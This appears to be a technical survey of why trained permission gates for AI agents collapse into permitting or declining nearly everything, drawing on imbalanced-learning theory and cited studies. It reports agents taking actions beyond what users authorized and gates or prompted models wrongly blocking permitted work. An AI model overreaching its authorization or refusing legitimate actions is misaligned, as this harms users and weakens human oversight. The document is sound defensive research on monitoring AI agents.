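# Majority-Class Collapse in Learned Permission Gates, and What Imbalanced-Learning Theory Predicts

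## Permission gates and what it means for one to collapse

A permission gate is a trained classifier that permits or declines an action before an AI system carries it out. Most of these systems are agents, which are language models that use tools to do things like run shell commands, send emails or make payments. The gate makes a decision that would otherwise fall to a person clicking "approve". It learns from examples, which usually contain far more permits than declines. Training on such data can lead to majority-class collapse, in which the gate gives the more common answer, here permit, to almost every input.

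Collapse is easy to overlook because a collapsed gate is right most of the time. It is also easy to misdiagnose, since at least three different faults produce the same permissive behaviour, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

### Between the agent and the action

An agent works in a loop in which it proposes an action, a surrounding program runs the action and returns the result, and the agent proposes the next one. The permission gate checks each proposed action before the program runs it. *ToolSafe* (Mou, Xue and colleagues, 2026) defines the gate as a function that takes the candidate action, the history of earlier actions and their results, the user's request and, where available, the tool descriptions, and returns a label. If the label is permit, the program runs the action. If it is decline, the program usually sends the agent a reason so that the agent can try something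 else.

Designers differ over how much of this a gate should see. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the gate sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' output. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that persuasive text from the agent could otherwise sway the verdict. Many actions never reach a gate. Claude Code lets file reads and edits inside the project through without a check. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, runs most commands in a sandbox, a restricted environment, and sends only requests to step outside it for review. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a snapshot of 10,000 actions, 720 went to review and the reviewer approved all but 7.

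Neither product uses a trained gate in the sense meant here. Anthropic described its gate as the general model Sonnet 4.6 working from a written template of rules, and OpenAI's reviewer was the general model GPT-5.4 Thinking. The guardrail in *OSGuard* (2026), a safety benchmark for agents that operate a computer, is also a prompted model. Such a judge isn't trained on a set of labelled permits and declines, so there is no imbalance to correct. Its bias comes from the general model and the prompt, and can favor either permitting or declining. In *SteerBench-Work*, Serdar and Mertayak (2026) ran 30 configurations of prompted models on workplace decisions. The models wrongly held back 28.1% of authorized actions and let through 1.0% of unsafe ones. In *StepGuard*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) found the opposite bias in a small prompted model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which judged 98.9% of safe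 cases correctly but 22.2% of unsafe ones.

A trained gate learns its parameters from labelled requests. *Beyond Static Sandboxing* (2026) describes a 1.5-billion-parameter language model fine-tuned on 273 block-or-allow examples from live sessions. Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on about 3,000 synthetic demonstrations, then trained it further by reinforcement learning. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, trained a 355-million-parameter text classifier on 500 task descriptions to decide which of fifteen permissions each task needs. Most of those tasks need only a few permissions, so "deny" is the more common label and the imbalance is reversed.

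### From labelled requests to a verdict

The gate learns from pairs (x, y). The request x is the action plus whatever context the gate sees, and the label y is +1 for permit and −1 for decline. For each request, the gate computes a score s, also called the logit, which is positive for permit and negative for decline. The formula p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)) converts the score into a probability of permit, so a score of 0 gives 50% and a score of 3 gives about 95%.

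Training usually measures error with the cross-entropy loss, which for one example is log(1 + e^(−ys)). The loss is small when the score is large and has the right sign, and it grows roughly in proportion to the size of the score when the sign is wrong. With a score of 3, an example labelled permit contributes a loss of about 0.05 and an example labelled decline about 3.05. Gradient descent adjusts the parameters in many small steps, each in the direction that lowers the average loss fastest. A permit example pushes its score up with a force of 1 − p, and a decline example pushes its score down with a force of p. At a score of 3 those forces are about 0.05 and 0.95, so each example that the gate already gets right has little effect on the parameters.

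A language model that writes out its verdict fits the same scheme. Its loss applies to every token in the answer, and its score is the difference between the logits for the two possible verdicts.

The last component is the threshold, the score above which the gate permits a request. It defaults to 0, but an operator can change it after training without changing the parameters. Raising it makes the gate reject some requests it used to permit, both good and bad. Noyan stored the classifier's probabilities for 100 test tasks and applied different cutoffs to them. Raising the probability cutoff for granting a permission from 0.5 to 0.8 lowered the average severity-weighted risk of surplus permissions from 0.65 to 0.42. It also lowered the share of tasks that received every permission they needed, from 78% to 73%.

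### Why accuracy hides a collapse

In this example, a gate receives 10,000 requests, of which it should permit 9,700 and decline 300. The imbalance ratio, the number of permit examples for each decline example, is about 32. These proportions are realistic because users approve 97% of the permission prompts in Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The table compares a gate that permits everything with an imperfect gate that correctly declines some requests.

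| | Permits everything | Imperfect gate |
|---|---|---|
| Correct permits, of 9,700 | 9,700 | 9,312 |
| Correct declines, of 300 | 0 | 240 |
| Accuracy | 97.0% | 95.5% |
| Decline recall | 0% | 80% |
| False-decline rate | 0% | 4% |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 88% |

The useless gate scores higher on accuracy, and the two rates below accuracy in the table show why. Decline recall is the share of the 300 bad actions that the gate declines. Subtracting it from 100% gives the first error rate, the rate of missed declines. The second error rate, the false-decline rate, is the share of the 9,700 acceptable actions that the gate declines. Balanced accuracy is the plain average of the success rates on the two classes, so each class counts for half regardless of its size. A gate that gives every request the same answer always has a balanced accuracy of 50%.

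Accuracy makes a collapsed gate easy to spot when the classes are nearly equal. Serdar and Mertayak's benchmark has 56 cases that should proceed and 50 that should not, so an always-proceed gate scores 52.8% and an always-hold gate 47.2%, and neither looks like a good result. On an imbalanced test set, accuracy can hide the collapse. One of the sets that Mou and colleagues used has 868 safe tool calls and 352 unsafe ones, so a gate that permits every call scores 71.1%. Qwen3Guard, a guard model built to moderate text, scored 70.6% on it, which sounds mediocre but functional, but it caught only 6 of the 352 unsafe calls, a recall of 1.7%.

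Pooling the two kinds of error into one rate causes the same problem. Anthropic reports them separately. Its gate wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls and let through 17% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user authorized. That is roughly 40 errors of one kind and 9 of the other, for a pooled rate of 0.49%. With no gate at all, there would have been 52 errors and a pooled rate of 0.52%, so pooling makes a gate that stops about five dangerous actions in six almost indistinguishable from no gate. The 17% is also less certain than the 0.4%, since 9 misses in 52 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The errors differ in severity too, because a wrongly blocked call in Claude Code typically makes the agent retry once, whereas a dangerous action that gets through can destroy a production database.

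Reporting only one of the rates is no better. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested several gates on shell commands that invoke harmful tools, each paired with a harmless twin. Qwen3Guard had a false-decline rate of 0.0% on the twins because it blocked no commands, harmful or harmless.

### Three states that look like permissiveness

Suppose a gate permits nearly every new action, including those it should decline. Its results on the examples it trained on may look quite different from those on held-out examples, which its developers kept back for testing. The tables below use invented figures to show the patterns to look for.

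**In state (a), the gate permits even the training examples labeled "decline."** It has not learned to distinguish good actions from bad ones. Its scores for bad actions are positive and mixed with its scores for good ones, so moving the threshold to catch bad actions also declines good ones at a similar rate.

| State (a) | Training | Held-out |
|---|---|---|
| Decline recall | 1% | 1% |
| Acceptable actions permitted | 100% | 100% |

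**State (b): the gate classifies every training example correctly but permits new actions it should decline.** It has fitted the declines in its training data but does not generalize from them to similar cases.

| State (b) | Training | Held-out |
|---|---|---|
| Decline recall | 100% | 20% |
| Acceptable actions permitted | 100% | 99% |

A classifier can fit its training data perfectly and still do badly on new examples, with most of the errors falling on the rare class. Lyu, Zhou and Zhong (2025) showed this in simulation in *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification*. They trained linear classifiers on 100 examples with 200 features each, few enough examples for a perfect fit, and made one class progressively rarer. The error on new examples rose towards 100% for the rare class and fell towards zero for the common class. Balanced accuracy therefore fell towards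 50%, the score of a gate that permits everything. These were simple classifiers on artificial data, but the last layer of a neural network usually has the same linear form. Lyu and colleagues also found the same gap between training and test scores on film reviews, using features from a pretrained language model and a rare class of 2%.

**State (c): the gate ranks actions correctly but has its threshold in the wrong place.** Bad actions score lower than good ones, but nearly all of both score above 0. With the default threshold, the recall figures look just like those of state (a), but the two sets of figures diverge once the threshold moves.

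| State (c) | Training | Held-out |
|---|---|---|
| Decline recall, threshold at 0 | 1% | 1% |
| Decline recall, threshold raised | 96% | 91% |
| Acceptable actions permitted, threshold raised | 98% | 97% |

The states can overlap. A gate in state (b) may still rank new actions fairly well, in which case some of its errors on new data also come from a misplaced threshold. A single held-out figure reveals little about which state a gate is in. Qwen3Guard's 1.7% could come from any of the three, or from the fact that it had learned to moderate text. On another of Mou and colleagues' test sets, where many of the user requests were themselves harmful, its recall was 85%. Telling the states apart requires at least the recall on the training declines and a check on the ranking. The distinction affects the choice of remedy, because the best-known negative result about reweighting, which means multiplying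 the loss on each example by a factor that depends on its class, applies only to state (b).

### Separability and margins on a line

That result and much of the related theory use a few terms that can be explained in one dimension. Here, each request is represented by one number, such as how closely the action matches what the user asked for. D marks a training example labeled decline, and P marks one labeled permit. The gate permits every request to the right of a boundary, and a request's score is its position minus the boundary's.

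```
    D     D                 P     P     P     P
----1-----2-----3-----4-----5-----6-----7-----8---->
             ^     ^
            2.5   3.5
```

These data are separable, meaning that some setting of the model classifies all of them without error. Any boundary between 2 and 5 does so. If we add a decline at 6.5, between two permits, no single boundary can classify every point correctly, so the data are no longer separable for this model.

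A more flexible model could fit the stray decline by predicting a decline in a small region around 6.5. An overparameterized model has enough capacity to fit every training label this way, including the wrong ones. Gates with millions of parameters per training example plausibly have this much capacity. But extra capacity doesn't help when identical inputs have different labels. Wu and colleagues give the example of the command "make clean && make", which removes build files in one project and deletes source code in another. A gate that sees only the command text cannot tell the two cases apart.

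The margin of a class is the distance from the boundary to the nearest training example of that class. A boundary at 3.5 gives both classes a margin of 1.5. A boundary at 2.5 gives the declines a margin of 0.5 and the permits a margin of 2.5. Both boundaries classify every training example correctly, but the first declines a new bad action at 3 and the second permits it. The second boundary is a small example of state (b). Lyu and colleagues use a single margin for the whole classifier, defined as the smallest value of label times score over the training set. This margin is positive exactly when the classifier gets every training example right.

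Training usually continues after the error on the training set reaches zero, and this later part is called the terminal phase. The loss can keep falling during it because cross-entropy never quite reaches zero. With the boundary at 3.5, the examples at 2 and 5 each contribute a loss of about 0.20. Doubling every score cuts that to 0.05, and doubling again cuts it to 0.002, without changing any verdict. In a larger model, the boundary can also keep shifting during this phase. An overparameterized gate may never reach the terminal phase. If training ends or stalls before the gate has fitted its declines, it remains in state (a), whatever its capacity.

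## How permit labels come to dominate the training data

"Imbalanced data" covers three conditions that affect a permission gate differently. Dangerous actions are rare, so even correctly labelled data contains few declines. Reviewers approve many of the dangerous actions they see, so some labels are wrong, and most of the dangerous mistakes are "permit" labels. Finally, the declines that someone has confirmed are few in absolute number, sometimes only dozens.

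Each condition can occur without the others. A million correctly labelled prompts, 1% of them dangerous, have an imbalance ratio of 99 but contain 10,000 examples of a decline. A set of 50 permits and 50 declines is balanced but may be too small to learn from. More data would help with a small set, but it does little about wrong labels, because the same reviewers will make the same mistakes at the same rate. Reweighting and resampling change how much the declines count in training but don't correct wrong labels.

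### What approval records contain

Anthropic reported the 97% approval rate for Claude Code in August 2026. In March, it had reported 93%, which would make the imbalance ratio about 13 instead of 32. The rise could come from a change in the mix of actions that trigger a prompt, and not only from users becoming less careful.

Most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, so a high approval rate is partly correct. But users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, against 3% of individual permission requests. The 39% rate shows that the same users often push back when they are looking at something they want to read, though it doesn't estimate how many commands they should refuse, because people reject plans for many reasons unrelated to danger. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview study of software practitioners, found that they don't always read a request in full when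 they review it, and compares this to how people get used to repeated security warnings.

Users also turn off permission prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission checks. A developer who logs every executed action as a permit would therefore collect many permit labels for actions that nobody considered.

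Some real approvals are clearly mistakes. Anthropic used a model to re-grade sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. In 6.3% of the manually approved sessions, the agent did something the user had not explicitly requested that was about as serious as deleting rows from a production database. The rate is presumably much lower in ordinary sessions, since this sample included only flagged ones.

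Confirmed declines are much harder to collect. Anthropic tested its gate on 52 real overreaching actions, taken from sessions where an employee had denied the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The set is small because an agent has to attempt something dangerous in a real session, and then someone has to capture and label the attempt.

Anthropic does not report training its own prompted gate on these approvals. The approval rates are evidence of what the training data would look like if a developer trained a gate on such records, but they are not evidence of how Anthropic's gate behaves.

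### How often reviewers catch a dangerous command

A 97% approval rate could come from careful reviewers who see few dangerous commands or from careless ones who see many. To find out which was true, Anthropic planted dangerous commands and counted how many people noticed. It did this before changing Claude Code's default to auto mode, in which a classifier reviews actions instead of the user.

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour was being measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it never ran anything dangerous.

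Only 143 of the 1,053 testers (13.6%) declined the planted command. The rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. Each tester saw only one planted command, so this drop compares different people, but it fits the interview evidence on habituation. Anthropic's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), and its rate stayed flat regardless of session length. The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved and allowed 6 that testers declined.

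The 13.6% may not carry over to real work. The testers had no code of their own at stake, which could have made them careless, though knowing about the evaluation could have made them more careful. Anthropic was also making a case for its own product.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) found better reviewing in a separate experiment. Participants declined 45% of unsafe requests with a conventional approval prompt (66 of 120 approved) and about 76% with a prompt designed around the consequences of the action (29 of 120 approved). Most of that gain came from the extra information, since a chronological log with the same facts reduced unsafe approvals to 39 of 120. The difference between the log and the consequence-based prompt could be chance.

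With the conventional prompt, participants approved 55% of the unsafe requests and declined about 8% of the legitimate ones. Better prompts narrowed the gap between these error rates, partly by making participants warier in general. Approvals of legitimate requests fell from 91.7% to 85.8%.

### A worked example of one-sided labels

This example combines Anthropic's two figures with an invented one. Suppose that 1% of prompts are dangerous, and that reviewers decline 13.6% of those and 3% of all prompts. For 100,000 prompts, the labels would be as follows.

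| Action | Number | Labelled decline | Labelled permit | Chance of a decline label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 1,000 | 136 | 864 | 13.6% |
| Harmless | 99,000 | 2,864 | 96,136 | 2.9% |
| All | 100,000 | 3,000 | 97,000 | 3.0% |

About 95% of the decline labels (2,864 of 3,000) belong to harmless actions. This share depends on the invented figure of 1% for how many prompts are dangerous. It would be 77% if 5% of prompts were dangerous, and over 99% if 0.1% were.

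Suppose a gate can distinguish dangerous actions from harmless ones and gives one verdict for each kind. It makes the fewest errors on these labels by giving each kind its more common label, which is "permit" for harmless actions and also for dangerous ones, by 864 to 136. The gate that best matches its labels therefore permits everything, including the dangerous actions. It matches 97% of the labels, while a perfect gate, which declines exactly the 1,000 dangerous actions, matches only 96.3%.

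This result doesn't depend on the guess of 1%. It holds whenever reviewers decline fewer than half of the dangerous actions and fewer than half of the harmless ones. The 45% from the conventional prompt in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* would still produce it, but the 76% from the consequence-oriented prompt would not. Improving the approval screen can therefore change what the best-fitting gate does without any change to the training method.

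Random labelling errors are far less harmful. *Who Said What* (2017) trained a neural network to read handwritten digits after changing half of the training labels to a randomly chosen wrong digit. Its test error rose from 1.01% to only 2.29%, and with 80% of the labels wrong it was 8.23%. Because the errors were spread over nine wrong digits, the true digit still had 20% of the labels in the 80% case, while each wrong digit had about 9%. A permission gate has only one possible wrong label for a dangerous action, which is "permit". In the example, 86.4% of the dangerous actions have that label, and collecting more labels of the same kind would only reinforce the error.

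### What balanced weights recover

The labels in the example still contain useful information, because reviewers decline dangerous actions almost five times as often as harmless ones. Balanced weights make use of that difference by multiplying the loss on each decline by the imbalance ratio, here w = 97,000/3,000 ≈ 32.3, so that the two classes have equal total weight.

If an action has probability q of carrying a decline label, permitting it has an expected weighted loss of wq, and declining it has an expected loss of 1 − q. Declining has the lower loss when wq > 1 − q, or q > 1/(1 + w). With w at 32.3, the cut-off is 3%, down from 50% without weights. Dangerous actions are well above the cut-off at 13.6% and harmless ones are just below it at 2.9%, so the reweighted gate declines dangerous actions and permits harmless ones.

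The same change appears in the scores. A gate that minimizes the ordinary cross-entropy loss gives dangerous actions a score of log(0.864/0.136), about 1.85, and harmless ones about 3.51. Both scores are positive, so the gate permits both kinds of action. This is state (c), in which the gate ranks actions correctly but its threshold is misplaced. Balanced weights subtract log(32.3), about 3.48, from each score, which leaves −1.63 for dangerous actions and +0.04 for harmless ones.

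The +0.04 margin is very thin, and the example favors reweighting, partly because it assumes the gate learns true probabilities. If the gate instead memorizes each label, it fits the 864 mistaken permits as firmly as the 136 correct declines, and reweighting can lose its effect.

The example also treats all harmless actions alike. Suppose a tenth of them are merely annoying, such as installing an unwanted package, and reviewers decline 20% of those. The other harmless actions then have a decline rate of about 1%, and the overall rate is still 3%. The reweighted gate now declines every annoying action along with every dangerous one, for a false-decline rate of 10%. Moving the threshold doesn't fix this. Reviewers decline the annoying actions more often than the dangerous ones, so a gate that has learned the labels well will rank the annoying actions as more likely to be declined.

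The labels are just as misleading when developers use them for testing. The perfect gate declines only 136 of the 3,000 actions labelled "decline", so its measured decline recall is 4.5%. Its measured balanced accuracy is 51.8%, barely above the 50% that a gate permitting everything would score. A developer who trusted those labels could easily conclude that the perfect gate had collapsed.

### What a decline label records

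The wider difficulty is that a decline can express a preference, as it does when an action is annoying but harmless. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) distinguishes whether a task requires an action from whether the user wants the agent to ask first. A user who requests an airport ride may still want to confirm the booking.

In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) set out to predict such preferences. They asked each of 205 people in the United States to decide, in 20 imagined scenarios, whether an AI assistant could share their data with a tool. The possible answers were "always share", "yes, but ask me next time", "no, but ask me next time" and "never share". For the prediction task, they kept only the "always" and "never" answers of people who had given enough of them, which left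 7,563 decisions, 5,244 to allow and 2,319 to deny.

Their predictor combines a trained model, which compares a user with others who made similar choices, with a language model, which reads the user's background and past decisions along with the trained model's high-confidence suggestions. It predicted 85.1% of decisions correctly. It allowed 15.2% of the requests that users had denied and denied 14.8% of those they had allowed, so it had not collapsed. The imbalance was mild, at 2.3 allowances for each denial, and the researchers had set the trained model's threshold to make its two error rates equal.

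Without a history of the user's decisions, the model was 66.9% accurate, below the 69.3% that a predictor would get by allowing everything, and it wrongly allowed 30.6% of denied requests. Adding past decisions on one to four queries raised accuracy to 77.7%. Keeping only the most confident predictions gave 94.4% accuracy, but those covered about a quarter of the requests.

At these error rates, most of the predictor's declines would be wrong on data as imbalanced as Claude Code's. Given 97,000 acceptable requests and 3,000 that the user would refuse, it would correctly decline about 2,500 and wrongly decline about 14,400, so only about 15% of its declines would be correct.

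The 85.1% also measures agreement with what people chose, and people often chose to share too much. When the assistant presented unnecessary data as necessary, participants shared it 78.2% of the time. They refused well under half of these requests, which is the condition that makes permitting everything the best fit in the worked example. A predictor could match such choices closely and still share a lot of data that no task needed.

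*Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested the same predictor against what tasks required, using Claude Sonnet 5 as the language model. The test used tool calls from a security benchmark for agents, some necessary for the task and some excessive. Giving the predictor a history of correct decisions from other tasks, instead of no history, reduced the share of excessive calls it allowed from 8.1% to 2.2%, weighted by the harm they could do. It also reduced the share of necessary calls allowed from 96% to 88%. Because the comparison is between correct labels and none, it is better evidence that good labels help than that bad ones do harm. The same labelling rules produced the history and scored the results, which probably makes them look better than they should.

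Even the direction of the imbalance can depend on how researchers code the answers. Cui, Ding and Bi (2026), in *Structure-Aware Transformers for Hierarchical Authorization in Personal AI Agents*, trained a neural network on data from the same user study. They counted only "always share" as a permit and grouped the other three answers as non-permits, which could include people who were happy to share if asked. Participants chose "always share" only about a third of the time, so permit is the rarer label under this coding.

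The data were also missing 78% of the possible labels. Cui and colleagues left these blank. Treating them as refusals would have created many false declines. They trained the network on 150 of the participants plus 500 synthetic ones, and tested it on 51 people who were not in the training data. The network scored a randomly chosen permit higher than a randomly chosen non-permit about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

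### Whether a gate inherits its teacher's errors

Labels can also come from a model. Logs from a system like Claude Code's auto mode record a model's verdicts, and a developer could train a smaller gate on them, with the larger model as its teacher. *Suggested Change Is a Separate Test for Memory-Retirement Gates* (Chen and Le, 2026) examined whether a related kind of gate picks up its teacher's mistakes.

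Their gates decide whether an assistant should delete a stored fact about its user. If a user who drives a blue sedan says they have sold it, the assistant should delete the old fact. If they mention test-driving a hatchback, that only hints at a change, so the fact should stay. Deleting corresponds to permitting here because it is the consequential step, which a gate should refuse when the evidence falls short.

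The teacher was the majority vote of three language-model annotators. Chen and Le used its labels on 532 examples to train the gate, a linear classifier on the internal states of Qwen3-8B, an open-weight language model. They then tested the gate on 109 examples with human labels, including 41 hints. The teacher had wrongly chosen deletion for 13 of the hints (31.7%), and the gate did so for 14 (34.1%). The error rates were similar, but the gate did not reliably repeat the teacher's particular errors. Only 6 hints were in both groups, and two unrelated selections of those sizes would share four or five on average.

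Chen and Le then deliberately made the labels worse by changing some or all of the teacher's 118 hint labels in the training data to "delete", and refitted the gate.

| Hint labels changed to "delete" | Hints wrongly deleted | Real changes correctly deleted | Unchanged facts wrongly deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.1% | 45.8% | 5% |
| 25% | 48.3% | 62.9% | 12% |
| 50% | 61.0% | 73.3% | 16% |
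| All | 85.4% | 100% | 35% |

Wrongful deletions of hints rose steadily with the share of bad labels. The gate also deleted more facts that had not changed, even though their training labels were unaltered. Mislabelling one kind of example in one direction made the gate more likely to delete in general. A permission gate trained on mistaken permits could plausibly become more permissive in the same way, including towards actions that its reviewers had labelled correctly.

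Chen and Le call this experiment exploratory. Most of the 109 test examples are unusually hard because they went to a person after the annotators disagreed, and with 41 hints the experiment can detect only differences of about 20 percentage points or more. The human labels are also not fully independent, since for 68 of them the person's choice between deleting and keeping always matched an earlier AI system's choice. The steady rise across the table is better evidence than the near-match between 31.7% and 34.1%, which could easily be luck in a sample this small.

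The paper also works out how errors in the labels distort the measured error of a gate. Let S be the gate's verdict, G the label and H the correct answer. When there are only two possible answers,

P(S ≠ G) = P(S ≠ H) + P(G ≠ H) − 2P(S ≠ H and G ≠ H).

The left side is the error a developer measures, and the first term on the right is the true error. The measured error is lower than the true error only if the gate shares more than half of the labels' errors.

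In the worked example, the gate that permits everything makes 1,000 true errors, one for each dangerous action. The reviewers mislabeled 3,728 actions, permitting 864 dangerous ones and declining 2,864 safe ones. Measured against their labels, the gate is wrong on every action they declined, which is the 2,864 safe actions plus the 136 dangerous ones they labeled correctly. That makes 3,000 measured errors, three times the true number. The other 864 dangerous permits count as correct because the reviewers approved them too.

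## What trained gates have been observed to do

No published report seems to describe a permission gate that learned from labelled permits and declines and ended up permitting everything. The idea that trained gates become too permissive rests on theory and on related systems, such as alert filters, fact-checkers and text moderators. Some of those systems come close to permitting everything, while others decline too often. In the clearest case of complete collapse, the gate declined everything.

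The record may be thin partly because developers often balance their data before training, so they never find out what the raw proportions would have done. *SafeThinker* (2026) describes a safety classifier trained on about 11,000 examples, with 1.2 harmless examples for each harmful one, a mix its developers chose to prevent class bias. Zheng and colleagues generated a pool of records that was 73% safe, then drew equal numbers of safe and unsafe records from it.

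### Classifiers that came close to permitting everything

Qwen3Guard, a text-moderation model, caught 6 of 352 unsafe tool calls in Mou and colleagues' test and none when Zheng and colleagues ran it on the same test set. In each of Zheng and colleagues' three repetitions it scored 71.1%, exactly the share of safe calls. This failure seems to come from using a text moderator to judge actions, so it is weak evidence about imbalance.

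A closer parallel is a model that can explicitly abstain. In *Decision Shifts, Lost Label Functionality, and an Inconclusive Grounding Audit*, Feng (2026) trained 64-million-parameter language models to imitate three larger teacher models on questions about restaurants. For 100 of the test questions, the models had to answer or abstain, and abstaining was correct for 67. When the training data included all the teachers' responses, the models never correctly abstained in any of three runs with different random seeds. Feng then used a separate classifier to remove responses that were probably wrong and give more weight to those most likely to be right. Abstention recall rose from zero to about 75%, and the models still answered all 33 questions that had an answer.

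In the human-labelled training questions, "abstain" outnumbered "answer" by 66 to 34, so the collapse did not follow the human labels. But those labels covered only a small part of the training pool, and the models learned from the teachers' decisions. The most likely explanation is that the teachers answered too readily and the models copied them, as a gate would copy careless reviewers. Test results alone can't confirm this, because a model that fitted bad labels and a model that never learned good ones would both answer everything.

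Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, observed that a model gradually became more permissive during training. The model, a fine-tuned version of Qwen3-4B-Instruct, reads security alerts from a simulated company network and either closes them as harmless, which corresponds to permitting an action, or passes them on. Canale left ten attack types out of the training data, then tested the model on 83 alerts from those types and on new alerts of familiar types.

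| Training | Familiar attacks wrongly closed | Unseen attacks wrongly closed | False alarms correctly closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pass over the labelled alerts | 11% | 36% | 89% |
| One pass, then reinforcement learning (six runs) | 14–34% | 43–86% | 94–99% |
| Two passes over the labelled alerts | 2% | 13% | 89% |

All six reinforcement-learning runs closed more attacks of both kinds than the model they started from. The rewards may explain this. They were +1 for closing a false alarm, −1 for closing an attack, +0.5 for passing on an attack and 0 for passing on a false alarm. If an alert has probability p of being an attack, the expected reward is 1 − 2p for closing it and 0.5p for passing it on. Closing therefore has the higher expected reward whenever p is below 0.4, and among attacks, the model probably gives the lowest p to unseen ones.

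Canale treats this as a hypothesis, and a direct attempt to counteract the incentive had mixed results. With a penalty five times larger for closing an attack, two runs wrongly closed 43% and 70% of the unseen attacks, compared with 57% and 68% before. This may be because the training method, GRPO, samples several answers to each alert, compares their rewards and rescales the differences. If some of the sampled answers close an attack alert and others pass it on, the rescaling cancels out the size of the penalty.

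The drift also depended on where training started. In a separate run that included every attack type, the model wrongly closed 26.9% of attack alerts before reinforcement learning and 15.6% after it. The same procedure made one model more permissive and another less permissive, and both ended up in a similar range. Each run had few effective updates, because only 18 to 39 of the 320 groups of sampled answers contained any difference in reward to learn from.

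That lack of differences suggests the models already handled most of their training alerts correctly. Together with the higher error on unseen attacks, it points to state (b), in which a gate fits its training declines but misses new ones. A misplaced threshold, state (c), could still account for some of the errors. Every fine-tuned model gave a confidence of 0.9 with every answer, so the stated confidence was no use for setting a different threshold.

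Reinforcement learning doesn't always produce a drift like this. *RH-Detect* (2026) describes a model that learned to estimate the probability that another model had exploited a flaw in its task instead of doing it properly. Over 588 training steps, its reward stayed stable and its answers didn't move steadily towards an extreme. This was a single run, and the reward depended on the stated probability rather than a choice between actions.

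Fine-tuning can also make a guard stop refusing harmful prompts without making it comply with them. Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, fine-tuned guard models on 2,000 harmless instruction-following examples. IBM's guard model, Granite Guardian, had refused 17 of 20 harmful prompts before fine-tuning. Afterwards it neither refused nor complied with any of them, and its output was incoherent. With such a guard, a program that runs every action not explicitly declined would let everything through, while one that requires an explicit permit would block every action.

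Granite Guardian fits none of the three states, because it no longer gives verdicts. A second guard, WildGuard, fell from 7 refusals to 1, although its internal activations still separated harmful prompts from harmless ones about as well as before. This result is closer to state (c), but 20 prompts are too few to conclude much from.

### Gates that came to decline too much

*Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (Scrivens, 2026) reports the clearest complete collapse of a gate. A small neural network steers a simulated robot around obstacles, and at each step the gate accepts or rejects a proposed random change to the network's parameters. About 19% of the proposals are safe, so "reject" is the right answer roughly four times as often as "accept".

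Scrivens retrained one gate, a small network, every 50 steps on the data gathered so far. It rejected every change after step 42 of 500. Over the whole run, it accepted 1% of safe changes and 2% of unsafe ones. A gate with the same architecture, trained only once, on 200 examples, accepted 42% of safe changes and 37% of unsafe ones. This second gate did not collapse, but it barely distinguished safe changes from unsafe ones. When a gate separates them this poorly, rejecting every change is the most accurate policy, at about 81%.

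The gate collapsed into the more common answer, here "decline", as the theory of imbalanced data would suggest. This result is weak evidence about the cause. The collapse began at step 42, before the first scheduled retraining at step 50, so retraining doesn't obviously explain it. Scrivens also used a fixed random seed, and another seed might have given a different result. The published figures for this gate cover only new proposals, so they don't show whether it also rejected the safe changes in its training data, which would be the mirror image of state (a).

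Scrivens's larger networks are easier to classify. They fitted all 1,000 training examples, but when they judged new proposals from the raw parameters, they accepted unsafe changes at about four-fifths the rate of safe ones. This resembles state (b), although they made errors on both classes.

The filtered training in Feng's study also made the model collapse towards caution on another part of the test, which had 167 claims to label as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. The last label is the counterpart of declining to answer a question. It was correct for 89 of the test claims and 117 of the 253 human-labelled training claims, so it was the most common label, but not overwhelmingly so. With two of the three random seeds, the model gave it to all 167 claims. With the third, it correctly identified about 4 of the 44 supported claims and none of the 34 refuted ones.

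A model could call a claim supported or refuted only if that label had a probability of at least 0.55 and a lead of at least 0.10 over "not enough information". In the two collapsed runs, the highest probabilities were 0.542 and 0.545. These figures don't establish that the threshold was slightly too high, or that this is state (c), because they describe only the top-scoring claim in each run. They don't show whether the model ranked the other supported and refuted claims above the ones that lacked evidence. Lowering the threshold to 0.54 might not have released even the top claim, since it would still have needed the 0.10 lead. Feng did not adjust the threshold after seeing the test results, which kept the test fair but leaves the state unresolved.

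A gate trained on balanced data can still decline too often. Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which leaned heavily towards permitting, on balanced data. The resulting gate, StepGuard, caught 91.1% of unsafe cases but also declined 30.7% of safe ones. The researchers then applied reinforcement learning and compared several ways of correcting the bias.

| Training | Decline recall | False-decline rate | Accuracy |
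|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 91.1% | 30.7% | 79.7% |
| Standard GRPO | 88.3% | 24.7% | 81.5% |
| Safe examples raised to 70% | 76.2% | 15.5% | 81.4% |
| GRPO with fixed weights, 1.5 safe to 0.5 unsafe | 77.5% | 14.6% | 81.8% |
| Balance-GRPO | 86.4% | 21.6% | 82.2% |

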